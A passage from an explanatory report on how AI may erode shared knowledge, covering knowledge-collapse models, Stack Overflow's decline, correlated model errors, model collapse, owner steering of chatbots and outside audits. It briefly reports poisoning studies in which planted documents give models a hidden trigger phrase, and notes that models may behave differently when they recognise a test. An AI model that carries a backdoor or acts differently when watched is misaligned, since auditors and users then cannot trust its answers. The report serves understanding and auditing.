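Whether this spiral ends at zero depends on how much people cut their effort when the reward for it falls. The threshold is an elasticity of 4, meaning that a 1% fall in the reward reduces effort by about 4%.

This number comes from the case where general knowledge is already scarce. If the stock halves, the effort needed to maintain it falls to about a quarter. With an elasticity of 2, people's actual effort falls only to a half, so the stock recovers. With an elasticity of 6, their effort falls to an eighth, so the stock keeps shrinking.

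Below an elasticity of 4, a community that starts with some general knowledge always settles at the same positive level. More accurate AI lowers that level, but the level approaches zero only as accuracy grows without bound.

Above 4, the stock of general knowledge can have three steady states, or levels at which it would stay constant: zero, a high level, and an unstable tipping point between them. A community above the tipping point moves towards the high level, and one below it drifts to zero. More accurate AI lowers the high level and raises the tipping point until, at a critical accuracy, the two meet and disappear. Beyond that accuracy, general knowledge vanishes in the long run, however much the community started with. Even excellent personal advice is then useless, because nobody has the general knowledge to apply it.

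### A simpler version

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, offer a simplified equation for the stock of general knowledge:

G′ = (1 − δ)G + λe

G is the current stock of shared knowledge on a scale from 0 to 1, G′ is the stock in the next period, δ is the share that goes out of date each period, and λ is how much a unit of effort adds. With δ = λ = 0.1, effort of 0.8 keeps the stock at 0.8, because people add 0.08 each period and 0.08 goes out of date. If AI halves effort to 0.4, people add only 0.04. The stock then falls to 0.76 after one period and about 0.54 after ten, and eventually levels off at 0.4.

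The stock of shared knowledge eventually levels off rather than collapsing, because losses shrink along with the stock while additions stay at 0.04. A tipping point requires effort to depend on the stock and to drop steeply once the stock gets low.

Suppose people stop studying when the stock of shared knowledge falls below 0.5, because they no longer understand enough to benefit. In a community where AI reduces effort to 0.52, the stock settles at 0.52. In one where AI reduces effort to 0.48, the stock falls below 0.5 after 27 periods, effort stops, and the stock declines to zero. One period earlier, the two communities would have had similar stocks, about 0.54 and 0.50, so someone watching only the stock could easily miss the danger.

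Kallel and El Louadi write at one point that a higher λ lowers the accuracy at which collapse begins. The original model implies that a higher λ raises it, because a community is more resilient when effort adds more to general knowledge.

### Better pooling and synthetic data

Forums, search engines and open repositories let more people pool what they learn, which raises n in the original model. A larger n always increases general knowledge and welfare, and it also slowly raises the critical accuracy. In very large communities, each tenfold increase in n raises it by roughly the same amount.

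Acemoglu and colleagues also consider AI that improves the pooling of knowledge while giving personal advice. In that case, general knowledge still vanishes as the advice becomes ever more accurate, unless pooling improves fast enough too. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, a companion paper by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, adds that a single global AI aggregator can pool knowledge worse than several specialised ones.

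Another extension adds synthetic data, which AI systems generate without human effort. A steady inflow of this data keeps general knowledge from falling to zero, so the worst outcome is a low but positive stock. More accurate advice still lowers both the best and the worst outcome. Acemoglu and colleagues find synthetic data most promising where a machine can check the results, as in games and formal proofs. In open-ended writing, models that train on other models' output may get worse.

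### Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site for programmers, is the best-documented case. In 2024, Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues reported that its activity fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They measured the decline against similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and against mathematics forums, where early ChatGPT was less useful. A general decline in online forums would have affected those sites too, so the comparison is good evidence that ChatGPT caused much of the fall.

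The number of new questions has since dropped much further, as the monthly counts in KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026) show.

| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (release of ChatGPT) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

Almost half of the total fall came before ChatGPT. Techzine's *What does the drought at Stack Overflow teach us?* mentions a rival explanation, that moderators treated newcomers harshly and closed their questions as duplicates. The later figures have no comparison group, so they can't show how much of the fall since 2023 is due to AI.

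PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* points out that the counts also exclude reading, answers and edits, and that the site still holds about 24 million questions and 36 million answers. Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) reports that a Stack Overflow executive made a similar defence in October 2026, saying that people have changed how they get at the knowledge but that it has not disappeared. The archive does remain, but answers from 2022 seldom explain a fault in software released in 2026.

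The loss would matter less if only easy, repetitive questions had disappeared. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) used an AI system to classify 54,600 Python programming questions by difficulty. In the three years after ChatGPT's release, the share of basic questions fell from about 33% to 7%, while the share of advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. Easy questions declined most on topics the site had already covered thoroughly.

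The number of advanced questions may have fallen sharply even as their share grew, although Han and colleagues conclude that complex knowledge persists. If the study's percentages held for the whole site, the number would have fallen 86%, from about 16,000 in November 2022 to about 2,200 in December 2025.

*Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (Kim, Vitale and colleagues, 2026) compared the years before and after ChatGPT's release. People who had mainly answered questions posted fewer answers. Those who had mainly asked questions posted more, but their answers became more like ChatGPT's, and askers accepted a smaller share of them. Counting answers would therefore overstate how much people were still adding to shared knowledge.

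### Wikipedia and news sites

The evidence on Wikipedia is mixed. Neal Reeves and colleagues compared twelve language editions before and after ChatGPT's release and found no fall in reading or editing, although readership grew more slowly in languages where ChatGPT was available. In 2025 Liang Lyu and colleagues found that views and edits declined more for articles that closely resembled what ChatGPT would write. In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation reported that human page views had fallen by about 8% in a year. Editors usually start out as readers, so a fall in readers now could mean fewer editors some years later.

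News sites pay their reporters with money from advertising and subscriptions. A reader who gets the story from an AI summary on a search page may never visit the site, which then earns less. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. Participants clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of Google visits that showed an AI summary, compared with 15% of visits that did not. They clicked on a link inside the summary in only 1% of the visits that showed one.

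Summaries may appear mainly on questions that need no further reading, so they may not cause the whole gap. If they did, clicks on ordinary results would fall by about 8% overall with summaries on 18% of searches, as in Pew's data, and by about 23% with summaries on half of all searches.

In January 2026 the Reuters Institute published data from the analytics company Chartbeat showing that Google sent news sites about a third fewer visitors in November 2025 than a year earlier. Google has disputed such claims and said that the total number of clicks it sends to websites is fairly stable. Visits are only an indirect measure of whether the public is losing knowledge. To find out, researchers would have to measure original reporting, for example by counting the council meetings that reporters attended.

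### Real loss or a move to private venues

Kallel and El Louadi point out that the Stack Overflow figures would look the same if programmers had moved their discussions somewhere less visible. Techzine reports that 20,000 organisations use Stack Internal, the company's private product. The effect of such a move on the public depends on where the answers end up.

| Where the answer ends up | Who can find it later | How to detect it |
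|---|---|---|
| Another public site, such as GitHub or Reddit | Anyone | Count new answers on the same topic across several sites |
| A company's internal wiki | Its employees | Ask companies how many new entries they add |
| A private conversation with a chatbot | The user, and perhaps users of later models trained on it | Ask AI companies for anonymised counts, then test later models on the same problems |
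| Nowhere, because nobody writes it down | Nobody | Search for a solution months later |

A more direct test would start from problems instead of websites. Researchers could collect 200 error messages that first appeared in new software in 2021 and 200 from 2026, then check how many had a working public solution within six months. A drop from 160 to 150 would mean that programmers had mostly moved to other public sites, while a drop from 160 to 60 would mean that far fewer problems were being solved in public. The researchers should also give the unsolved errors to several chatbots. If the chatbots solved most of them, programmers would be less badly off, but they would depend on the companies that run the chatbots.

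Contributions can halve because everyone posts half as often or because half the contributors leave. Kallel and El Louadi expect departures to play a larger role in a collapse, so they suggest measuring the two separately.

### Objections to the model

The model depends on the elasticity of effort, which nobody has measured. An elasticity of 4 is high, since it means that a 10% fall in the reward cuts effort by about a third. Kallel and El Louadi doubt that doctors, lawyers and engineers respond so strongly, because licences, liability and reputation also keep them learning. They propose comparing teams or firms that receive capable AI at different times, although that would measure only the short-term change in visible contributions. The fall in posting on Stack Overflow doesn't measure the elasticity either, because a programmer who stops posting may still study just as hard.

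A second objection is that the basic model assumes AI adds nothing to general knowledge. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, has given biologists a large public collection of new predictions. Kallel and El Louadi extend their equation with a term for such contributions. In the example, if AI added 0.04 in each period, the stock would stay at 0.8 even though people had halved their effort. The stock would also stay at 0.8 if AI doubled λ to 0.2, for instance by helping people write up their private solutions for others. But a contribution counts only if people can use it, and mathematicians can't yet do much with a proof they don't understand.

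According to Kallel and El Louadi, the theory also makes a testable prediction that AI advice will eventually get worse in fields where general knowledge has passed the tipping point. So far this has not happened in programming, where models have kept improving while posting on Stack Overflow fell sharply. But AI companies can run and test programs automatically, which gives them a source of synthetic data that medicine and law mostly lack.

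In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that everyone in the model is alike and lives for one period. Real communities include older experts who mainly teach and maintain what others know. She compares them to grandmothers, who in many societies spend their later years helping younger relatives survive. These experts do not work for the private benefit that AI replaces, so they would keep contributing when novices stopped. In the model, they would provide a steady inflow, like synthetic data, that would keep general knowledge from falling to zero.

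This is a good objection to predictions of total collapse within a generation or so. It is weaker over a longer period, because today's experts learned as novices. If novices now learn much less, there may be too few experts to play this role in thirty years. A large decline would also be possible even with a steady inflow.

### A cap on accuracy

In the model, welfare rises with AI accuracy up to a point and then falls. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore examine a policy in which a regulator adds random errors to AI advice. The regulator first suppresses the advice completely, so that people rebuild general knowledge through their own effort, and then allows it with a permanent cap on its accuracy. *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a plain-language summary from the MIT Stone Center, says a two-phase policy is necessary in general, but according to the paper,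 a community that still has enough general knowledge can skip the first phase.

The paper's own mathematics gives reasons for caution about both the ban and the cap. It uses average welfare over an endless future to compare policies, so a temporary ban does not reduce the calculated welfare, even if patients go without useful advice for ten years. The ban also works only if the community is still above the tipping point that would exist without AI. In very large communities where collapse is possible, the ideal accuracy is more than 80% of the critical accuracy, so a cap set 25% above the ideal would allow the collapse it was supposed to prevent. A regulator who doesn't know the elasticity of effort could easily make an error of that size.

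Kallel and El Louadi think a general cap is politically unrealistic, because no company wants to make its product worse and governments would have to agree on limits that are hard to verify. They consider rules for particular professions more feasible. Robbins likens the cap to spoiling food so that children have to forage. She would instead employ senior practitioners to audit AI output and correct the knowledge it draws on.

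Some of the benefit may be possible without deliberate errors. In the Turkish school trial, a chatbot that gave hints instead of answers largely prevented the loss of learning. Someone who wants to keep learning could use such a tool, while a patient in an emergency could still get the best answer available.

### Paying contributors

People contribute too little in the model because they earn nothing from the part of their effort that helps others. Paying them could correct this, but only if the money rewards new contributions. Much of the money currently goes to whoever owns the archive. When OpenAI made a deal with Stack Overflow in 2024, the volunteers who wrote the answers received no share, and some tried to delete their work in protest. Schemes that charge AI companies for access to news sites are better suited to funding new work, because publishers can spend the money on reporters,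 though they don't have to.

Suppose an AI company paid Stack Overflow $10 million a year. Splitting the money among the site's 36 million existing answers would pay 28 cents for each and give nobody a reason to write another. If the site paid only for answers to new questions, currently about 12,000 a year, it could pay more than $800 for each. At that price, people would probably invent questions and have a chatbot answer them, so the site would have to spend some of the money on checking.

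Experiments from before chatbots suggest that recognition may motivate contributors at least as well as money. In 2010 Yan Chen and colleagues reported a field experiment on Google Answers, a service that paid people to answer questions. Higher payments produced longer answers but not better ones. Jana Gallus found in 2017 that giving newcomers to the German-language Wikipedia a purely symbolic award made them about 20% more likely to be active in the following month. Neither experiment shows what would bring back contributors who now get their own answers from a chatbot.

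In *Discussion of “AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse” and the geopolitical backdrop*, Fetzer argues that markets already pay well for private predictions but poorly for validation and public reasoning. He calls for public and community institutions that reward verification as well as novelty. A forum could do this by paying contributors only after an independent user has confirmed that their solution works. It would measure success by the number of new problems with a confirmed public solution rather than the number of posts.

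### Verdict on novelty

People used shared knowledge without adding to it long before AI, and programmers could always seek private help. Stack Overflow has crossed a threshold as a source of new answers, though AI was not the only cause. It still has reputation points and volunteers, but it now gets fewer than 1,000 questions a month. We won't know whether public programming knowledge as a whole has crossed a threshold until somebody checks how many new problems still get a public solution.

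The threat to Wikipedia is exaggerated, since volunteers still maintain it and the measured decline in reading is modest. News sites that depend on search visitors may reach a point where they can't earn enough to keep paying reporters. General knowledge across a whole field could in theory collapse, but no study has shown that any field is near the tipping point.

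## Finding errors and biases shared by everyone who uses the same models

On a public forum, other readers can correct a wrong answer. When a chatbot gives someone a wrong answer in private, they have to ask somebody else to check it, and that check is poor if the other person has consulted the same model.

Suppose a patient asks five doctors whether she needs an operation, and each is right 80% of the time. If they make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 94% of the time. If all five instead repeat the answer of one model that is right 80% of the time, the majority is right only 80% of the time. She then learns no more from their agreement than from a single answer, as with five online accounts run by one person.

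A shared model can be worth using despite this drawback. One that was right 96% of the time would be right more often than a majority vote of the five doctors judging independently. But whenever the model was wrong, all five doctors would be wrong, and a second opinion would not reveal the error.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

Even if the patient's doctors use different models, those models may make the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers only on questions that two models both got wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, when random choice would have produced 33%. Among 349 models on another, the figure was 42%, against 13% for random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when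 they came from different companies.

Random choice is a weak baseline for shared errors, because tempting wrong options attract people too. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter baseline, with other models' answers used to estimate how tempting each question's wrong options are. This identifies pairs of models that are unusually alike, but it cannot show whether models are more alike than people, because the baseline uses only models' answers.

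A majority vote among models corrects fewer errors when the models make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and erred independently, their majority would be right more than 99% of the time. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but a user cannot tell which one.

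Language models also make similar errors when forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini for probabilities on 568 questions whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. If n forecasts have equally large errors with correlation r, their average is as accurate as the average of n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r) independent forecasts. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are therefore equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasts. Spiro puts the correlation between human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3, and at 0.2 three people would be equivalent to about 2.1.

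Some of the models' correlation comes from the events themselves. When something happens that every sensible forecaster rated at 10%, they all miss by 90 points, whatever tools they used. Also, the human range comes from other research, so a fair comparison would need people's forecasts on the same 568 questions.

Spiro also looked for signs that human forecasters had absorbed the models' errors, using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release. Their predictions moved towards the models' answers, but no more than expected from people learning what was going to happen. The study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. The forecasters were also much more accurate than the models and had little reason to copy them.

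Shared judgements matter most to people whom every institution assesses in the same way. Kim and colleagues simulated up to 20 employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If all 20 employers ranked applicants at random, almost nobody would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants got none. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable, and competent human recruiters would also have rejected them. The harm falls on good applicants whom all the models underrate, and counting them requires an independent assessment of each applicant.

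### Measuring variety when there is no right answer

Many requests, such as one for a story or a slogan, have no wrong answers to compare, so researchers measure variety instead. One method turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and calculates how similar the lists are. A score near 1 means the texts have nearly the same content. Another method sorts answers by idea and calculates the effective number of ideas, which accounts for how common each one is. If 90% of people give one idea and ten other ideas get 1% each, there are 11 ideas, but the effective number is about 1.7.

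*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) reports an early experiment in which 293 people wrote very short stories. Some could get one story idea from GPT-4, some could get up to five, and the rest had no AI. Readers rated the stories by writers with AI ideas as more creative and better written, and the less creative writers gained most. But stories from the one-idea group were about 11% more similar to each other than those written without AI. Each writer had a good reason to use the tool, and a reader who saw only one story would not notice the loss of variety.

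Using several models may not restore variety in the answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on 100 open-ended requests, putting each request to each model 50 times. In 79% of cases, a single model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same company wrote an identical motto for a self-help page, and models from different companies shared whole phrases in an advertisement for phone cases.

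In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that answers to the same request are bound to look alike. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, 20% to 32% scored above 0.8 for similarity. Jiang and colleagues' pairs passed that mark two to three times as often, so some of the effect survived the stricter comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues also reject the description of the best-known example, in which answers to a request for a metaphor about time were said to form two clusters, "river" and "weaver". They found one dominant idea and many rare ones. "River" appeared in 80.5% of their own set of answers and 90.2% of the original set.

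Neither paper collected answers from people. Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett did in a 2025 study and, as Kim and colleagues note, found that models' answers to creative tasks were much more alike than people's. So the concentration seems real, though its size depends on the measure and the topic.

The loss of variety may also be easy to reduce. Schaeffer and colleagues increased variety just by changing the prompt, and *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* argues that the loss depends on how people and AI divide the work. But most users have no reason to ask for an unusual answer. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues trace part of the problem to alignment, the training that makes models helpful and acceptable, which can also narrow the range of opinions they express.

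### Narrower topics in science

The largest study of variety in research is Hao, Xu and colleagues' *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (*Nature*, 2026). They used a language model to identify AI-assisted work among 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers and received 4.84 times as many citations as those who did not. But AI adoption shrank the range of topics by 4.63% and reduced engagement between scientists by 22%, according to the University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities*. Hao and colleagues suggest that AI draws researchers towards fields with plenty of data.

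Productive scientists may have been quicker to adopt AI, which would explain part of the individual gain. The papers also span several eras of AI, so the narrowing is not specifically an effect of chatbots. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) associates AI adoption with more novel and more cited papers, especially when researchers adapt the method to their field. This novelty can coexist with the narrowing, because a hundred papers may each combine ideas in a new way while all studying the same few well-documented proteins.

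In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, Messeri and Crockett (2024) warned of scientific "monocultures", in which a few methods, questions and viewpoints crowd out the rest. Researchers may believe they are exploring every promising hypothesis when they are exploring only those that AI can test. A 4.63% reduction is far from a monoculture. To see whether one is forming, an assessor could track the share of projects that use unusual methods or new data, and check whether such projects still get funding.

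### Training models on the output of models

Variety can also shrink from one generation of models to the next. A toy case shows how model collapse can happen even when nobody adds a false number:

1. Draw 100 numbers from a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve.
2. Fit a new bell curve to them by maximum likelihood, which chooses the mean and variance that make those numbers most probable.
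3. Draw 100 numbers from the new curve, throw the old ones away and repeat.

Maximum likelihood measures the spread around the sample's own average, which lies a little closer to the sample than the true mean does. Each round's variance is therefore, on average, 99% of the previous round's. The expected variance falls to about 61% of the original after 50 rounds (0.99⁵⁰) and to below 1% after 500.

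The loss of variance affects rare cases most. When variance falls to 61% of its original level and the mean stays the same, a value that used to occur once in 370 draws occurs about once in 8,700. If the data were medical scans, the rarest diseases would disappear first. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) attributes collapse mainly to this steady loss of information about the real data.

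Suppose we keep the original 100 numbers and every later batch, and fit each curve to the whole collection. The first round still reduces the expected variance by 1/100, but the second reduces it by 1/400 and the third by 1/900. These losses shrink so quickly that the expected variance never falls below about 98% of its original value.

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues proved a similar result for simple linear models and tested the idea on small models that generate stories, molecules and faces. Errors grew when each generation's output replaced the earlier data. When they kept the original data and added to it, the language models did not get worse, but the face generator still worsened slowly and details such as glasses disappeared from its pictures. Making more synthetic data is a poor substitute for keeping real data: in *AI-generated data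 contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026), two to five times as many artificial medical reports and chest X-rays gave minimal protection.

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) finds that collapse persists in a mixture of real and synthetic data unless the synthetic share becomes vanishingly small. It holds the total amount of data fixed and compares the mixture with the same amount of real data, whereas Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask whether errors grow without limit from one generation to the next. Both findings can be true, because a mixture can do worse than real data alone without deteriorating indefinitely. *Position* (2025) likewise argues that a constant share of real data is sufficient but not necessary to prevent collapse. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) confirms this under standard assumptions, though it also constructs artificial cases in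 which collapse happens very quickly.

In October 2025, the marketing firm Graphite reported that about half of new English-language web articles in May 2025 were mostly AI-written, based on a sample of 65,000 articles going back to 2020. Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing tools, found some AI text on 74% of 900,000 new pages in April 2025, but only 2.5% were purely AI-written. These estimates depend on imperfect detectors, and the share has probably changed since. They also cover only new pages. Developers can still use archives from before 2022 and filter any newer text they add.

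Model collapse is therefore avoidable for subjects that those archives cover. It is harder to avoid for a disease or law that first appears in 2027, because every text about it will have been written when much of the web is AI-generated.

### When people and models learn from each other

A similar feedback loop can include people. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes that chatbots learn people's beliefs, repeat them back with added authority, and then learn the strengthened beliefs. A population could eventually become certain of something false and stop responding to contrary evidence.

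In their mathematical model, N − 1 people and one AI estimate the same quantity, such as the effect of a medicine. Each person makes noisy measurements of her own and reports her overall estimate to the AI, which combines the reports and tells everyone the result. She treats this result as independent evidence, although her own report helped to produce it. Lock-in occurs when

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

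Here λ₁ is the weight the AI gives each person's report, compared with taking it at face value, and λ₂ is the weight each person gives the AI's. The product on the left is the factor by which each trip from the people to the AI and back multiplies the weight of old evidence. At 1.1, the earliest evidence has about 117 times its original weight after 50 trips, so later measurements can hardly correct it. At 0.9, its weight falls to about half a percent of the original over the same number of trips.

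With 100 people, the two weights each only have to exceed 0.1 for lock-in to occur. But if the AI gave each person a hundredth of the weight, as in a simple average, lock-in would require people to trust the AI more than their own evidence. Nobody has measured these weights in real use. In the model, a "false" belief is any estimate that differs from the truth, so the error could be small.

Qiu and colleagues then used a small language model to simulate 100 people, whose starting opinions came from a Reddit debating forum. Each simulated person repeatedly consulted an "authority" that drew its views from the group. Opinions on all four topics ended near one extreme. This shows that the feedback loop can occur in a simulation, but language models told to trust an authority may adopt its views more readily than people do.

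Qiu and colleagues' evidence from real users is mixed. In 837,989 conversations with ChatGPT models, the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in people's messages fell over time among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. It tended to turn downwards when a new version arrived. After the researchers controlled for differences between heavy users, all six measures still pointed downwards, but only two were statistically significant. They call the evidence preliminary and say they don't know why the drops occurred.

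In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu and colleagues ask how fast an AI should learn from its users. Each person starts with one piece of information and keeps adjusting her belief towards those of her contacts and the AI. The AI updates by this rule:

new output = ρ × old output + (1 − ρ) × current average of people's beliefs

The average can give some groups more weight than others. At ρ = 0.9 the AI changes slowly, and at ρ = 0.1 it mostly repeats what people believe now. Those beliefs already overrepresent groups whose members listen mainly to one another, and an AI that updates quickly feeds the distortion back before other information can correct it.

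Acemoglu and colleagues prove that if the AI updates faster than a certain speed, practically no choice of group weights improves learning across all the plausible patterns of segregation and AI use. Below that speed, some choices do. Improving learning across all these patterns is a demanding standard, since a fast AI could still help a community whose structure its developers knew exactly.

When the majority group is twice as large as the minority and both rely equally on the AI, giving the majority more than 80% of the weight in the training data always harms learning. Favouring the minority helps only at intermediate levels of segregation.

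The paper's alternative is several local aggregators, each trained on the people who know a particular topic. These improve learning on every topic, and replacing them with one global aggregator worsens learning on at least one topic. The result assumes that each local aggregator learns only from the informed group, and that this group relies on it more than others do. Even separate local models, such as a hospital's and a farmers', might share a base model and so make many of the same mistakes.

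In *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*, Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026) combine declining human skill and declining data in one set of equations. They call this a conceptual framework without quantitative validation, so it adds a hypothesis but no evidence about how likely either decline is.

### Owners and governments that change the answers

A model that millions of people consult also gives its owner a way to change what they all read. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, provides clear examples. In February 2025, users found that Grok had been instructed to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI blamed an employee and removed the instruction. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorised change and started publishing Grok's instructions.

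Other changes were official. In July 2025 a user asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and it named misinformation. Musk promised to fix the reply, and the next day Grok named low birth rates instead. *The New York Times* later put 41 political questions to successive versions of Grok and found that by 11 July, updates had moved more than half of the answers to the right, though answers on some social issues had moved to the left.

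In 2023 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues had 1,506 people write about whether social media is good for society, some with an AI assistant that favoured one side. The assistant shifted both what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. Like other persuasion trials, the study tested one short session, so it is weak evidence about the effect of years of use.

Governments can require bias by law. Since 2023, China has required public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". In a study published in 2026, Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked Chinese and American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek's model and Baidu's Ernie Bot refused to answer about a third of them, far more than the American models did. Users can see that a refusal withholds information, but they get no such sign when an answer leaves out a massacre. Because the weights of DeepSeek's R1 were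 public, the American company Perplexity was able to retrain it to answer censored questions, and it released that version in February 2025.

### Planting text for models to absorb

Outsiders can try to influence a model by publishing text that it may pick up. The Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Russian websites, republishes propaganda in dozens of languages and has few human readers. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, estimated that the network publishes more than 3.6 million articles a year and suggested that they might be intended mainly for AI models.

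Researchers disagree about how well this works. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the Pravda network had spread, and 33% of the answers repeated them. Maxim Alyukov and colleagues tested four chatbots later that year and found that 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites, often with a warning.

The choice of questions explains much of the difference. NewsGuard began with stories known to come from the network, and some of its prompts assumed the false claim was true or asked the chatbot to write it up. Alyukov and colleagues found that the network's sites appeared mainly in answers about obscure topics with few reliable sources. When a chatbot searches the web for such a topic, it may find only those sites.

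Neither test shows that models absorbed the text in training. If an answer comes from a live search, it improves as soon as the company blocks the site, but absorbed text stays in the model until further training removes it. An auditor can tell which is the case by turning off search and asking again.

Laboratory studies suggest that text planted in training data can change how a model behaves. In 2025 Daniel Alber and colleagues replaced 0.001% of a training set with medical misinformation. The resulting models made harmful errors more often but did as well on standard medical tests as models trained on the original data. In a training set of a trillion tokens (words or parts of words), 0.001% is 10 million tokens, or 10,000 articles of 1,000 tokens each. The same year, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 250 planted documents could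 make models of several sizes produce gibberish whenever a secret phrase appeared. Planting a political belief is harder, because the model also reads many texts that contradict it, and developers filter out duplicates and low-quality sites.

### How an outside audit would find a bias

An auditor can look for such biases without access to a company's training data:

1. Fix a large set of questions in advance, including obscure topics and questions that should have uncontroversial factual answers.
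2. Write matched pairs, for example the same question about protests in two countries or about scandals in two parties.
3. Ask every question many times, in several languages, through the app that the public uses, with web search on and off.
4. Repeat the whole set on a schedule and after every update, and keep the answers.
5. Have people from different political camps grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them.
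6. Compare the results with those of other models and with sources that do not depend on AI.

To have an 80% chance of detecting that refusals rose from 10% to 20%, the auditor needs about 200 different questions per version. With only 20 per version, she would expect two refusals before and four after, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Auditors can detect one owner's interference by comparing models, but to find an error that all the models share, they need outside evidence, such as court records or a panel of experts who answer without AI. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, or show its bias only on a topic that nobody thought to include. Auditors can reduce these risks by keeping some questions secret and collecting the answers that models give volunteers in ordinary use.

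An audit can show that answers changed on a certain date, but rarely why. The same bias could come from an order, a careless update or unbalanced data. To find out, investigators would need the company's instructions to the model, its training records and a log of who approved each change. xAI's published instructions cover only part of this, since training can change a model's answers while its instructions stay the same.

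### Separate verdicts on accidental and deliberate cases

Accidental shared errors are an old problem that AI makes worse. Whole generations have learned the same mistake from one textbook, and newspapers have copied errors from Wikipedia, whose editors later cited the articles as confirmation. People can still catch a model's mistake by looking up the law or asking an expert who has not used AI. The problem would cross a threshold if such independent checks became too rare to find, and people might not notice because they would still appear to agree. Model collapse has not reached a threshold, since developers can keep their original data, and lock-in remains a hypothesis.

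Deliberate steering is also an amplified threat. Press owners and state broadcasters have long chosen what their audiences hear, and spammers planted pages for search engines before anyone planted them for chatbots. Competing models, disclosure rules and site blocking still help. But a chatbot's owner can change millions of private answers overnight and leave no public record, unlike a newspaper, whose rivals can quote what it printed. Where nobody keeps a dated archive of a chatbot's answers, nobody can show that they changed, so criticism and competition may fail and deliberate steering could become a threshold threat.

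## Estimating how fast the risks could grow

A dated archive of a chatbot's answers is useful only if somebody starts it before the answers change. Most other remedies depend on timing too, because courts, journals and legislatures need time to notice a problem, agree on a response and carry it out.

Suppose forgeries rise from 1% of the recordings disputed in court to 8%, then stay there. The courts notice at 2% and need two years to agree on new rules of evidence. If the share doubles every three years, it will be about 3% when the rules take effect. If it doubles every four months, it will reach 8% within eight months, and the courts will work under the old rules for another 16 months. Forgeries reach the same level in both cases, but slow growth gives the courts time to act before most of the harm occurs.

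Response times range from days to decades. OpenAI withdrew its flattering update to GPT-4o within days, while newspapers took decades to stop retouching photographs. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it became law in August 2024, when ChatGPT was nearly two years old. Procedural rules can delay even urgent decisions. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) points out that a key US meeting on authorising a Covid vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results, possibly because the regulator has to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead.

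### Comparing growth with response time

An assessor can compare the two in five steps:

1. Choose the capability that drives the mechanism, such as the cost of a convincing forgery or of a complete research paper.
2. Find out how fast it is improving.
3. Estimate how many people use it, and how fast that number is growing.
4. Estimate how long the institution needs to notice, decide and act.
5. Compare the load at the end of that time with the load the institution can handle.

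If the doubling time stays constant, then

growth during the response = 2^(response time ÷ doubling time)

Adding review capacity delays overload only briefly when submissions keep doubling. If a hypothetical journal can review 250 manuscripts a year and receives 125, it will reach its limit in one year if submissions double annually. Doubling the number of reviewers would delay that by another year. If submissions double every four months, doubling the number of reviewers would delay it by only four months.

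### METR's time horizon

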